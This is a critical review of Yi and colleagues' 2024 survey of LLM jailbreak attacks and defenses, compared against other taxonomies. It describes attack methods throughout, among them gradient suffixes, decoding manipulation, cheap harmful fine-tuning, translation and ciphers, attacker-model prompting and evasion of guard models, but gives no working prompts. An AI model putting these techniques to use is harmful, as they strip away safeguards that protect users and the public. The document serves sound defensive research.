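# Yi et al.'s 2024 survey of jailbreak attacks and defenses for large language models

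## The survey and the problem it addresses

A jailbreak is an input or manipulation that gets a safety-trained language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers published dozens of jailbreak attacks and many defenses in 2023 and the first half of 2024. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tries to bring both into one scheme. It sorts attacks by how much of the model the attacker can see, and defenses by whether they act on the prompt or on the model. The reasons for this scheme are easier to follow with a rough picture of how these models produce text and how developers get them to refuse.

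### Safety alignment and how it fails

A large language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results to get probabilities, which it uses to pick the next token. Training on very large amounts of text sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes logits. Training uses gradients, which measure how much a quantity, such as the probability of the correct next token, would change if each number it depends on changed slightly. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the operator places before the user's messages, usually hidden from the user.

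Yi and colleagues point out that the training text inevitably includes harmful material. Before releasing a model, developers therefore train it to refuse harmful requests, a process called safety alignment. In one common form, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. In another, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two outputs, and developers train a second model to predict these choices. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly, while limiting how far it drifts from where it started.

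Both methods make refusal more likely but not certain. Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues (2023), in *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks*, report a theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues that if alignment leaves a model any probability of behaving badly, some prompt exists that drives that probability up to 1. The result proves that such a prompt exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. Shayegani and colleagues also describe a more practical weakness. A model learns to handle an enormous variety of text, including odd encodings and obscure formats, but its safety training covers a much smaller range. Attackers look for requests that the model can handle but its safety training doesn't cover.

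The word "jailbreaking" is older than language models. *JailbreakZoo* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) traces it to software security, where hackers reverse engineer a system and exploit its flaws to gain privileges they should not have. Its example for language models is a dangerous question that a model refuses when asked plainly but answers when the question is part of a scene from a story. A typical jailbreak, like this one, changes the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. Yi and colleagues use the word more broadly and also count attacks in which somebody retrains the model until it stops refusing.

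Readers often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, a related problem. In an example of prompt injection from Shayegani and colleagues, a malicious seller hides text in a product page so that a shopper's AI assistant will recommend the product. The user is the victim in that case, whereas in a jailbreak the user is normally the attacker and wants something from the model that its developers have decided not to provide.

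### Dozens of names

Yi and colleagues describe 54 papers on attacks. Many of the attacks have names, such as GCG, PAIR, TAP, DeepInception, CipherChat, ArtPrompt and MasterKey, but the names are a poor guide to what the attacks do. In October 2023 two groups each published an attack called AutoDAN. One uses gradients to build a string of tokens that it adds to the request. Yi and colleagues classify it as a white-box attack, meaning one that uses the model's internals, such as its weights, gradients or output probabilities. The other evolves whole prompts by mutation and selection. They classify it as a black-box attack, which uses only the inputs and replies available to any user.

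Researchers had compared attacks no better than they had named them. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) complain in *JailbreakRadar* that attacks had been studied in isolation, either under mismatched settings or alongside only a few others. This is a problem for anyone defending a model, who would rather test each new release against one or two attacks of each kind, and assume the rest behave alike, than run 54 attacks every time. A developer who reads about a new attack would also like to know whether it is new in substance or a variant of something an existing filter already catches. A classification can help with both, but only if attacks in the same class respond to the same defenses, which has to be tested empirically.

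*SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), a "systematization of knowledge" paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Microsoft, still describes language models as "highly susceptible to jailbreak attacks". It offers its own taxonomy and reports tests of 13 attacks and 5 defenses.

### The paper itself

The survey has eight authors. Sibo Yi, Tianshuo Cong, Jiaxing Song, Ke Xu and Qi Li listed Tsinghua University as their affiliation. Yule Liu, Zhen Sun and Xinlei He listed the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou). Yi, Liu and Sun contributed equally, and Li is the corresponding author. They posted the first version to the preprint server arXiv on 5 July 2024 and a second on 30 August.

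The survey seems never to have appeared in a journal or at a conference. In February 2026, dblp, a standard computer science bibliography, listed it only as a preprint on its page for co-author Tianshuo Cong. That page gives venues for Cong's other work, including a 2025 conference paper with Yi on jailbreaking small language models, so the missing venue is unlikely to be an oversight. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, a paper from September 2026, still cites the survey as a preprint.

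Some of the survey's authors had also created work that it reviews. Cong and He helped create JailbreakEval, a toolkit for deciding whether a jailbreak attempt has worked. Cong also helped create FigStep, an attack on models that read images, whose question set appears in the survey's table of datasets. Such overlap is fairly ordinary in a young field, and it means the classification comes from people who had run such experiments themselves.

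Yi and colleagues list three contributions. The first is the taxonomy, with six classes of attack and eight of defense. The second is a diagram of how the attacks and defenses relate, which they include because a defense designed against one attack sometimes works against others. The third is a review of evaluation that covers the usual metrics, fourteen datasets of test questions and a handful of software toolkits. After a short discussion of related work, the survey covers white-box attacks, black-box attacks, prompt-level defenses, model-level defenses and evaluation, in that order. The discussion of nearly every class ends with a boxed paragraph of "takeaways" on its strengths and weaknesses. These boxes contain most of the authors' own judgments, for instance that filters which look for garbled text catch some white-box attacks well but also block too many harmless prompts.

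### Evidence at second hand

Yi and colleagues ran no experiments. Every success rate in the survey comes from other researchers' work, usually the paper that introduced the attack, and this limits how readers can use the numbers.

The survey reports very different success rates for two similar attacks. Safety training relies mainly on English, so a harmful request in another language may get past it. Deng and colleagues combined translated requests with malicious instructions and got unsafe output from GPT-4 40.71% of the time. Yong and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training data, which raised the rate at which they bypassed GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. The second figure is nearly double the first, though both are reported for GPT-4. The choice of languages may explain the gap, or the questions, or the judge, which is the rule, model or person that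 decides whether an attempt succeeded. The two figures alone are not enough to identify the cause, and the survey does not try to reconcile them. Yi and colleagues do acknowledge that researchers have no agreed way to decide what counts as a success.

Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, put the objection more strongly. In their view, an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a judge counts as having produced harmful output, describes the whole set-up, which includes the model, the version of the attack, the defense, the sample of questions and the judge. Changing any of these can change the rate while the attack stays the same. If they are right, ranking attacks by the percentages in a literature review is a mistake even when every percentage is accurate.

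A second limit is that Yi and colleagues state no search protocol or inclusion rule. They do not say which databases they searched, up to what date, or what would have excluded a paper. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, report a collection of 272 papers, last updated in May 2026, and say what kinds of work they kept. Their account is not a full protocol either (they started from earlier surveys and bibliographies), but a reader can tell what the collection is supposed to contain.

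Yi and colleagues conclude that attacks are becoming more effective and require less knowledge of the target model. This is one of the few general claims they make, and the lack of an inclusion rule weakens the evidence for it. Of the 54 attack papers, 35 describe black-box attacks and 19 describe white-box ones, but this ratio could as easily reflect what the authors happened to read, and it doesn't show change over time. Showing that attacks are becoming more effective would require success rates that are comparable across papers and years, which the survey does not have. Both parts of the claim may well be true, but the survey is weak evidence for either.

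None of this is unusual in a survey of a fast-moving field, and a classification can be useful without numbers. Hong and colleagues criticize how researchers measure attacks, but they call recent surveys, including this one, "useful conceptual maps", and that description seems about right.

### Was there a gap?

Yi and colleagues argue that another survey is needed because earlier ones don't cover defenses in enough depth. They grant that four earlier surveys, led by Shayegani, Esmradi, Rao and Geiping, summarize attacks well, but object that these "have not delved into introducing and categorizing corresponding defense techniques". They offer their new taxonomy "to fill the gap".

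The charge is wrong for at least one of the four surveys. Shayegani and colleagues have a section on defenses, where they classify the methods for protecting text models into six approaches, from hyperparameter tuning to adversarial training. They cover defenses for models that handle images, and for models that several parties train jointly, under separate headings. Esmradi, Yip and Chan (2023) include mitigation in their title, *A Comprehensive Survey of Attack Techniques, Implementation, and Mitigation Strategies*, and say in their abstract that they assess how well mitigation techniques work and where they fall short. The abstract doesn't show whether they *categorized* those techniques, so the charge might be true of them in a narrow sense. Still, Hong and colleagues credit both surveys with at least partial coverage of defenses in their table of the scope of earlier work.

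Two surveys that Yi and colleagues do not cite make the gap look even smaller. *Attacks, Defenses and Evaluations for LLM Conversation Safety* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) had covered the same three subjects five months earlier. It grouped defenses into three layers: the model's own training, guidance during text generation, and filters around the model. *Breaking Down the Defenses*, from March 2024, had already divided attacks into white-box and black-box and discussed mitigation.

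Read most charitably, Yi and colleagues' claim depends on the word "corresponding". Shayegani and colleagues were writing about adversarial attacks in general, and some of the defenses they list address prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. One could fairly say that they did not classify jailbreak defenses to match a classification of jailbreak attacks. That is a much smaller gap than the one Yi and colleagues describe, but the difference probably shouldn't count heavily against Yi and colleagues, since announcing a gap is close to a convention in surveys. A year and a half later, with all of these surveys already available, Hakim, Gharami and colleagues (2026) present theirs, *Jailbreaking LLMs*, as the "first unified rigorous systematization" of the threats.

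Yi and colleagues added the pairing of a taxonomy of jailbreak attacks with a taxonomy of defenses, and a diagram that links the two. The diagram is more interesting than the pairing because the relationships it shows could turn out to be false. In one example from the survey, Zhou and colleagues used gradients to find a string of text that makes a model harder to jailbreak when a defender appends it to a user's prompt. The string worked against both handwritten jailbreaks and GCG, which finds its attack strings by computation, so one defense covers attacks from both halves of the taxonomy. Yi and colleagues say that experiments in other papers have proven the relationships they draw, so each link is only as general as the models, questions and judge used in those experiments.

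## The survey's view: attacks by access, defenses by what they act on

Yi and colleagues sort attacks by the access they require. The best reason to do this is that a defender who knows what an attack needs also knows who can carry it out. If a company keeps its chatbot's weights on its own servers, users cannot compute gradients, because that takes the weights, but any of them can type a cleverly worded request. If the company publishes the weights, anyone with the right hardware can do both. The *SoK* from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Microsoft adds that attackers who need only a public interface can repeat and automate their attempts cheaply.

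Defenders differ in access too. A business that rents a model through a vendor's interface can screen or edit the prompts it sends, but it usually cannot retrain the model or read its gradients. Yi and colleagues describe prompt-level defenses as being for defenders without access to the weights or logits, and model-level defenses as being for those who can access and modify the weights. If the classes fitted these descriptions, that business would need to read only the prompt-level half of the defense chapter.

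Both arguments assume that the methods in each class need the access the label implies. Many do, but some of the best-known methods don't.

### Six classes of attack

The three white-box classes are gradient-based, logits-based and fine-tuning-based attacks.

In a gradient-based attack, someone with access to the model's weights calculates how each token in the prompt affects the chance that the model begins its reply by agreeing, then searches for extra text that raises this chance. GCG, the best-known attack of this kind, produces strings that look like gibberish. A filter can reject them because they have high perplexity, meaning that a language model predicts them poorly. Zhu and colleagues designed their AutoDAN, the one that uses gradients, to produce readable text that gets past such filters, but Yi and colleagues report that its highest success rate against Llama-2-chat, a model with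 strong safety training, was only 35%.

Logits-based attacks work because safety training makes a harmful reply improbable but not impossible. Zhang and colleagues forced models to pick lower-ranked tokens and got harmful text. Huang and colleagues changed only the decoding settings, the rules for choosing a token from the probabilities, and broke the safety training of 11 models. Zhao and colleagues used two small models, one safe and one unsafe, to shift the probabilities of a much larger one. Yi and colleagues note that a model forced to choose improbable tokens may produce incoherent or irrelevant text. Their definition of the class is a little off, because it covers attacks that construct a *prompt* from the logits, whereas these three leave the prompt alone and interfere with the output.

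Fine-tuning-based attacks exploit how easily further training undoes safety alignment. In studies the survey cites, an hour of training on 100 harmful examples with one graphics processor made aligned models much more vulnerable, and training on 340 examples produced models that gave harmful output 95% of the time. The survey mentions no weakness of these attacks, and its box on them warns that even mostly harmless training data can weaken safety alignment.

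The black-box classes are template completion, prompt rewriting and LLM-based generation.

In template completion, the attacker places the request inside a larger text so that answering it looks like part of another task. The text may be a fictional scene (scenario nesting), a series of examples in which an assistant complies (context-based attacks), or a program for the model to read or complete (code injection). These attacks exploit three abilities that developers want a model to have, which are role-play, learning from examples and understanding code. More examples seem to help the attacker, as context-based attacks with up to 128 of them reached nearly 80% success against Claude 2.0. Yi and colleagues say that template completion attacks require few resources and are effective against models not trained on them, but that safety training on such prompts counters them well.

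Prompt rewriting targets kinds of text that safety training rarely covers. CipherChat puts requests into ciphers and character encodings, and ArtPrompt replaces a sensitive word with a picture made of keyboard characters. This class also includes the translation attacks by Deng, Yong and their colleagues. Yi and colleagues expect these disguises to become easier for models to recognize as models get better at unusual languages and codes. They also put genetic algorithms, which evolve prompts by mutation and selection, in this class. These are an odd fit because they are a way of searching for prompts, and the prompts they find may be in ordinary English.

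LLM-based generation uses another language model to write the attack prompts. In PAIR, an attacking model writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and revises the prompt. TAP explores several revisions at once and discards the weak ones. Zeng and colleagues trained a model to rephrase requests using persuasion techniques from social science. Yi and colleagues don't identify a common weakness in the target or a limit on the attack for this class, and that seems hard to do because the label describes the attacker's tool. An attacking model can write fictional scenes, translations or anything else, so knowing that an attack belongs to this class tells a defender little about what the harmful prompt will look like.

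### Eight classes of defense

Prompt detection, the simplest prompt-level defense, blocks suspicious prompts before they reach the model. Jain and colleagues compute the perplexity of the whole prompt and of segments of it, and flag the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a model that gives every token in a text a probability of 1 in 50 has a perplexity of 50 on it. Alon and Kamfonas train a classifier on perplexity and prompt length. Prompt detection also flags some harmless prompts.

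Prompt perturbation defenses alter the prompt and check how the model or a safety filter responds. RA-LLM masks random words in several copies of a prompt and treats the original as malicious if the model refuses enough of the copies. SmoothLLM changes individual characters. Erase-and-check deletes tokens and runs a safety filter on what remains. These methods work best against attack strings that fail after small changes. Yi and colleagues object that the changes can make a prompt harder to read, and that random changes give unstable results. They do not list extra computation as a drawback, but the Shanghai *SoK* points out that defenses which avoid retraining often need several runs of the model, or calls to another model, to protect a single query.

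A system prompt safeguard puts safety instructions in the system prompt. Zheng and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts formed separate clusters in the model's internal representations even without a safety instruction, and that adding one moved both clusters in a similar direction, towards refusal. They then optimized the instruction to move harmful prompts towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. These safeguards require few resources and work against many attacks, but Yi and colleagues expect attackers to design prompts specifically to defeat them.

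Two of the model-level classes, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, are the training methods that produce safety alignment. Supervised fine-tuning is direct and only moderately expensive to run, but good examples are expensive to collect and the model may lose some of its general ability. Bianchi and colleagues found that too much safety data also causes over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. RLHF needs only people's choices between outputs, which Yi and colleagues say are cheaper to gather than expert-written examples. However, training is slow because the model has to generate text for the reward model to score. A fine-tuning attack can undo the alignment from either method with a few examples.

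Gradient and logit analysis uses signals from inside the model while it runs. Xie and colleagues compare a prompt's gradients with a pattern in the parameters most important for safety, and flag the prompt if the two are similar enough. Xu and colleagues mix the target model's logits with those of a safer model to make harmful tokens less likely and harmless ones more likely. Neither method retrains the target. However, a detector built on one set of prompts may fail on unfamiliar ones, and extra calculation at every token slows the output.

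Refinement defenses have the model check itself. The model may criticize and correct its own draft, or first analyze whether the request is ethical and legal and then use that analysis to guide its answer. These defenses depend on the model's own judgment, and Yi and colleagues warn that they may fail on a poorly aligned model.

Proxy defense uses a separate guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, to screen the protected model's inputs or outputs. The guard does not depend on how well the protected model is aligned, but attackers can target the guard too. The PRP attack gets the protected model to begin its reply with a string that makes the guard miss the harmful text that follows.

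### What the diagram links

Yi and colleagues' diagram linking their attack classes to their defense classes has no citations or numbers, so readers have to search the text for the experiment that supports a link. The diagram also doesn't show whether a defense stops an attack or only makes it somewhat less successful.

The bigger difficulty is that the diagram links classes of attacks and defenses, while the experiments tested individual methods. According to the text, perplexity filters do well against GCG. Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN is also gradient-based, but its readable strings can pass the same filters. A link between prompt detection and gradient-based attacks would therefore be right for GCG and wrong for AutoDAN. The text is a better guide than the diagram because it includes the details a reader would need to spot this.

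### Hard cases for the attack split

The most consequential misfit is fine-tuning, which Yi and colleagues class entirely as a white-box attack. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), the first example they cite, covers customers of closed models as well as attackers who hold an open model's weights. The customer uploads a dataset, the vendor trains the model on its own machines, and the customer gets access to the retrained model without ever seeing its weights. When Qi and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only training setting they controlled was the number of passes through the data. After training on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, the model followed nearly any harmful instruction. A second set of ten examples, which contained nothing explicitly toxic, trained the model to put obedience first. This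 also worked, so a vendor cannot rely on screening uploaded data for harmful content.

Classifying malicious fine-tuning as white-box gives up the main advantage of sorting attacks by access. A vendor who reads "white-box" as "only people with the weights can do this" will conclude that keeping the weights secret is enough. But *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a 2024 policy brief by Henderson, Qi and colleagues, concludes that a fine-tuning interface brings the risk of a closed model close to that of an open one. The label is still defensible, since fine-tuning changes the weights. Hong and colleagues' *SoK*, which counts control over a model as well as visibility into it, also classifies malicious fine-tuning as white-box.

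Two other attacks need almost the same information, but the survey puts them on opposite sides of its main split. Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN, the one that evolves whole prompts, scores each candidate by how likely the model is to give a particular reply to it. This requires output probabilities, which ordinary chat users don't see. Yi and colleagues describe this scoring but still list the attack as black-box, under genetic algorithms. Andriushchenko and colleagues' random-search attack makes random changes to a string and keeps those that raise the probability of an agreeable first word. It uses no gradients, but the survey lists it as gradient-based. The survey's logits-based class would have suited it better, since Yi and colleagues introduce that class as the one for attackers who have "only some information like logits".

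Later researchers also disagree on how to label these attacks. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses three common attacks to represent three levels of access, with PAIR as black-box, random search as gray-box and Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN as white-box. Gray-box here means that the attack uses some internal signals, in this case token probabilities, but not gradients. Only PAIR has the same label in the survey. The Shanghai *SoK* also labels AutoDAN white-box, but it lists random search as a black-box attack that uses a substitute model, so random search has a different label in each of the three papers. Some of this disagreement is probably unavoidable, because vendors differ in whether they let customers see token probabilities, and the same attack may be possible through one interface but not another. A gray-box class would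 at least make this dependence on the vendor clear.

Transfer causes a related problem, because an attacker can compute a GCG string on an open model and then use it on a closed one. Yi and colleagues report that such strings worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. They also describe a version by Sitawarin and colleagues that searches on a substitute model and uses the closed target's replies to choose among the candidates. The survey puts both attacks in its gradient-based class. "White-box" is accurate for the model on which the attacker builds the string, but the company that runs the closed model needs to know what access an attacker needs to use the string, and for GCG that can be as little as a chat window.

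ReNeLLM, an attack by Ding and colleagues, is a milder case. It first rewrites the request, for example by misspelling sensitive words, and then places it inside a task such as completing code or filling in a table. In the survey's terms, it combines prompt rewriting with template completion. Yi and colleagues describe both steps but file the attack only under scenario nesting, because each attack gets one place in their tree. Both classes are black-box, so this doesn't mislead readers about who can mount the attack, but a developer collecting rewriting attacks to test a filter could miss it.

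Only a few of the 54 papers are awkward cases, but they matter because GCG, AutoDAN and random search are among the attacks that researchers most often use to test models, and they are the ones a reader is most likely to look up.

### Hard cases for the defense split

Yi and colleagues distinguish prompt-level from model-level defenses in three ways. The introduction does so by whether the defense modifies the protected model. At the start of the defense chapter, prompt-level defenses adjust the prompt, while model-level ones leave it unchanged and fine-tune the model. Later sections use what the defender can access. The same defense can fall into different categories under different criteria, as the table shows by applying two of them to the eight classes. The last column is written from the position of a business that rents a model and can change only what surrounds it.

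| Class | Survey's level | Changes the model's weights? | Reads gradients or logits while running? | Can a customer of a hosted model add it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt detection | Prompt | No | Not the protected model's | Yes |
| Prompt perturbation | Prompt | No | Usually not | Yes |
| System prompt safeguard | Prompt | Usually not | No | Yes |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Model | Yes | No | Only if the vendor offers it |
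| RLHF | Model | Yes | No | Only if the vendor offers it |
| Gradient and logit analysis | Model | No | Yes | Generally not |
| Refinement | Model | No | No | Yes |
| Proxy defense | Model | No | No | Yes |

Three of the five model-level classes are in the wrong place by the introduction's test. Yi and colleagues write in the survey's own boxes that gradient and logit analysis "does not require updating the model weights", that refinement needs no additional fine-tuning, and that proxy defenses "do not depend on the target model". If defenses were sorted by access instead, gradient and logit analysis would belong at the model level, because it requires access to the model's internals. Refinement and proxy defenses still would not, because a user without access to the weights can ask the model to review its own draft or send the draft to a guard model.

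Some individual methods also blur the split between prompt-level and model-level defenses. Wang and colleagues hide a secret string in the system prompt and fine-tune the model so that the string triggers safe behavior, even after someone maliciously retrains the model. Yi and colleagues class this as a prompt-level defense, although it requires changing the weights. Conversely, one of the refinement methods they class as model-level adds the model's analysis of a request to the prompt, which model-level defenses are supposed to leave unchanged. Llama Guard appears both under prompt detection, as an example of a vendor's moderation system, and under proxy defense. Both placements are reasonable because it can classify prompts and replies, but they make a prompt-level class overlap with a model-level one.

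The best argument for the survey's taxonomy is that readers don't need exact boundaries between categories to find their way around a literature. A rough split still groups similar methods, and a reader looking for guard models will find a short, clear section on them whatever the chapter heading says. I think this argument is right about the fourteen classes, because most of their names describe a recognizable technique and their summaries are useful even where a paper or two is misplaced.

 

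It does not work for the two main splits, because people draw conclusions from them without reading further. A business that rents its model and takes "model-level" to mean "needs the weights" would skip the chapter on guard models and self-checking, both of which it could add without the vendor's help.

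## Other views: classify by cause, by technique or by several labels

Knowing what access an attack needs helps a company decide what to let its customers see and do. It helps less with retraining the model to resist the attack or writing a filter that recognizes the prompt. Researchers with those aims have built taxonomies on other principles that often group attacks Yi and colleagues separate.

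### Why the model fails

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to be helpful and to avoid harm, and a prompt can set these aims against each other, for instance by presenting a harmful request as an educational question. The second is mismatched generalization, which means that safety training doesn't cover everything the model can handle.

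Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, turn these two reasons into classes of attack and add two more classes. They start from regions of text called domains. The largest contains everything the model saw in pretraining, its initial training on general text. Two much smaller domains inside it contain the helpful and the harmful responses that developers use for safety training. These two domains overlap because helpfulness and harmfulness are scored separately, each from 0 to 1, so a response can score high on both.

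Attacks that exploit competing objectives target the overlap. Attacks that exploit mismatched generalization target the text outside both smaller domains, where the model has learned no safe behavior. Attacks in the third class, lack of robustness, target parts of the harmful domain with too few training examples, where a small change to the prompt can get an answer. GCG and both AutoDANs are in this class. Mixed attacks, the fourth class, combine at least two of the other three.

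This classification regroups much of the survey. Peláez-González and colleagues put translated requests and altered decoding settings in the same class because safety training covered neither, whereas Yi and colleagues call the first black-box and the second white-box. Peláez-González and colleagues also split the survey's LLM-based generation class, placing persuasive rephrasing under competing objectives and TAP under lack of robustness.

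Peláez-González and colleagues also examine mismatched generalization in more detail. If an attacker translates a request, a defender can check the prompt before it reaches the model or check the reply afterwards. Checking the prompt is much less useful if the attacker changes the decoding settings or writes the first words of the model's reply. They advise vendors not to offer functions that make this possible, but that advice cannot protect a model whose weights are public.

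Classifying jailbreaks by cause is difficult because the prompt alone doesn't reveal the cause. Peláez-González and colleagues themselves call Wei and colleagues' account a hypothesis. Their boundaries between categories depend on the safety training data, since missing examples mean mismatched generalization and scarce ones mean lack of robustness. Someone testing a closed model usually can't see that data, so they can't tell which of the two they have found. The model's developer can, and also gains most from knowing, because a missing kind of input suggests collecting new examples, while a conflict between objectives suggests changing how training weighs helpfulness against harm.

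### What the prompt looks like

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, want to detect jailbreaks, so they need classes that someone can recognize in a conversation. They object that many deployed filters rely on taxonomies of harm, which describe the content a model produces rather than how the attacker obtained it. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker works towards the goal through a series of messages that each look harmless. A filter for harmful content has little evidence of the attack until late in the conversation, but a filter for techniques might detect it earlier.

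Their taxonomy combines earlier classifications with observations from a red-teaming challenge, in which 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome attacked a model to find its weaknesses. Each student spent a two-hour session attacking Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. They worked mostly in Italian and produced 1,364 conversations, averaging about three adversarial prompts each. The researchers then labeled the conversations by hand, noting where techniques were combined.

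There are seven families of technique:

- impersonation and fictional scenarios, including role-play
- privilege escalation, where the user claims special authority or tells the model that its restrictions are off
- persuasion
- cognitive overload, which buries the request in a long or complicated task
- encoding and obfuscation
- goal conflict
- data poisoning

These families divide human-written prompts more precisely than the survey's classes do. The survey would probably count both a role-play prompt and a claim to be the system's administrator as scenario nesting, but the two are worded differently, and a filter might need different examples to learn each. Giarrusso and colleagues also put attacks that split a request into innocent-looking pieces under cognitive overload, while Yi and colleagues treat them as a kind of cipher. The families are less useful for classifying GCG's gibberish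 or malicious fine-tuning, because Giarrusso and colleagues concentrate on readable prompts that any user could type.

The challenge is decent evidence that people can apply these labels to real conversations, but weaker evidence that the families cover what attackers do in general, because all the participants came from one course and attacked one small model. Some of the nine tasks, such as getting the model to reveal a hidden word, did not involve harmful content.

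Classifying by technique and by cause sometimes produces the same groups. For example, Giarrusso and colleagues link two techniques, encoding and obfuscation, to one cause, mismatched generalization. Someone writing a filter can use the technique label without knowing whether the proposed cause is correct, but choosing training data requires some explanation of why the attacks work.

### One label or several

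Many attacks combine techniques, so anyone building a taxonomy has to decide whether an attack can be in more than one class. Xu and colleagues, who wrote the Shanghai *SoK*, give each attack a single label for its dominant mechanism, in order to keep overlap small. They have seven types:

| Type | What the attacker relies on |
|---|---|
| Logprob-based | Token probabilities, gradients or similar signals that guide a search |
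| Shuffle-based | Small edits to the text, such as reordering it |
| LLM-based | Another language model that writes or refines prompts |
| Multi-round | A conversation that leads the model towards the goal |
| Flaw-based | A specific weakness, such as poor handling of some languages |
| Strategy-based | Persuasion or framing designed by people |
| Template-based | Variations on complete, ready-made prompts |

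Their five types of defense follow the order in which a system handles a request. Pre-filters check the prompt, system prompt defenses add instructions, fine-tuning changes the model, intra-process defenses intervene while it generates text, and post-filters check or revise the reply. This scheme counts guard models and self-checking as filters, which avoids the main problem with the survey's "model-level" label.

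Giving each attack a single label makes it easier to choose a small set of tests. Xu and colleagues list 34 attacks and chose the ones in their benchmark to cover every category. But someone has to decide which of an attack's mechanisms is the main one, and researchers disagree. Xu and colleagues classify DeepInception as a multi-round attack, while Yi and colleagues classify it as scenario nesting. Hong and colleagues implement it as a fixed template that they send to the target once.

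Hong and colleagues take the opposite approach and give each method every label that applies. They first sorted their papers with help from GPT-4.1, then reviewed them by hand and revised the labels over several rounds. The first of their three linked taxonomies classifies attack techniques. The second divides defenses into detection and mitigation, then by where they act. The third lists nine kinds of model vulnerability, such as overreliance on user instructions and susceptibility to role-play. A reader can therefore look up both an attack's technique and the weakness it probably exploits, although Hong and colleagues caution that the labels alone don't establish causes.

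They argue that a single dominant label hides combinations of techniques, and their own coding supports this. Of the 20 attacks they implemented, 16 have more than one technique label. That figure is somewhat inflated, because seven of the 16 have a second label only because Hong and colleagues count "behavior vulnerabilities", a class about the model's weaknesses, as an attack technique. Without that class, nine of the 20 still have at least two labels, so choosing one label per attack would lose information about nearly half of them.

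An attack can have several labels and still lack one that applies. Hong and colleagues label ReNeLLM as intent concealment and as LLM-generated, but not as obfuscation or word substitution, although rewriting the request is one of its two steps. A developer looking for rewriting attacks could miss it in both their taxonomy and the survey.

Multiple labels are better for finding attacks, but they also make comparisons awkward, because an attack with three labels would count towards three averages. Hong and colleagues advocate multiple labels, yet when they compare kinds of attack in their experiments, they put each of the 20 attacks into exactly one of five groups.

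### One attack and two defenses under each scheme

Different schemes can classify the same attack very differently, as they do with GPTFUZZER. This attack uses a language model to vary existing jailbreak templates, tries the variants on the target, and builds on those that a judge counts as successes. The table shows how four groups of researchers classify GPTFUZZER and two well-known defenses.

| Taxonomy | GPTFUZZER | Llama Guard | SmoothLLM |
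|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | Prompt rewriting, by genetic algorithm | Prompt detection and proxy defense | Prompt perturbation |
| Peláez-González and colleagues | Lack of robustness | Attacks only | Attacks only |
| Xu and colleagues | Template-based | Pre-filter | Post-filter |
| Hong and colleagues | Heuristic search and LLM-generated | Not listed | Prompt modification |

All the labels for GPTFUZZER are accurate. Yi and colleagues label it by its search method, Xu and colleagues by its starting material, and Hong and colleagues by both its search method and the tool that writes the variations. Peláez-González and colleagues, who list the attack as LLM-Fuzzer, label it by the weakness it exploits. Under Giarrusso and colleagues' scheme, the label would depend on the finished prompt, which might use role-play in one run and a claim of authority in another.

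The two attempts to classify by cause both group GPTFUZZER with GCG and Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN, whereas the survey classes GCG as white-box and the other two as black-box. Peláez-González and colleagues put all three in the same class. Hong and colleagues give them the same vulnerability label, "conditional compliance", which means that the model produces unsafe output only under particular conditions. The agreement is less impressive because this label is so broad. Hong and colleagues apply it to ten of their 20 attacks, and nearly every successful jailbreak creates conditions under which a model complies when it otherwise wouldn't.

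The disagreement over Llama Guard is about where it is installed. Xu and colleagues call it a "pre-filter", while Luo and Han use it as an output guard in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. The survey's classification is the most complete because it lists Llama Guard under both uses. Anyone assembling a system of defenses needs to know every place a tool can go, and a scheme based on stages can show this if it allows a tool to appear at more than one stage.

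SmoothLLM makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt, runs the model on each, and follows the majority of the replies. Yi et al. and Hong et al. classify it by the first step, while Xu et al. classify it by the last. Hong et al.'s scheme is designed to record combinations and allows labels for both steps, but they chose one. They classify JailGuard, which also alters copies of a prompt and compares the replies, as an output defense, so the two similar defenses share no label.

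### What became of the access split

The later researchers all kept the attacker's access to the model in some form, but most gave it a smaller role. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, by Luo and Han (September 2026), is the clearest case of direct adoption. It cites the survey for its definition of black-box access, the division of attacks into white-box and black-box, and two kinds of black-box attack, template-based and LLM-based.

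They adopt the scheme with changes. They limit the white-box category to transferable attacks and name it accordingly, which addresses the survey's ambiguity about GCG. They have no class for prompt rewriting, and they classify attacks that use translation as template-based and GPTFUZZER as LLM-based. For defenses, they replace the survey's split between prompt-level and model-level methods with a six-stage pipeline, adapted from other papers, that runs from training to output guards.

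Giarrusso and colleagues also describe the survey as classifying attacks by access, but they wrongly add that it separates manual from optimized attacks. Both papers reproduce the survey's top-level attack split more accurately than the details below it, though two papers are not much evidence of how a field uses a survey.

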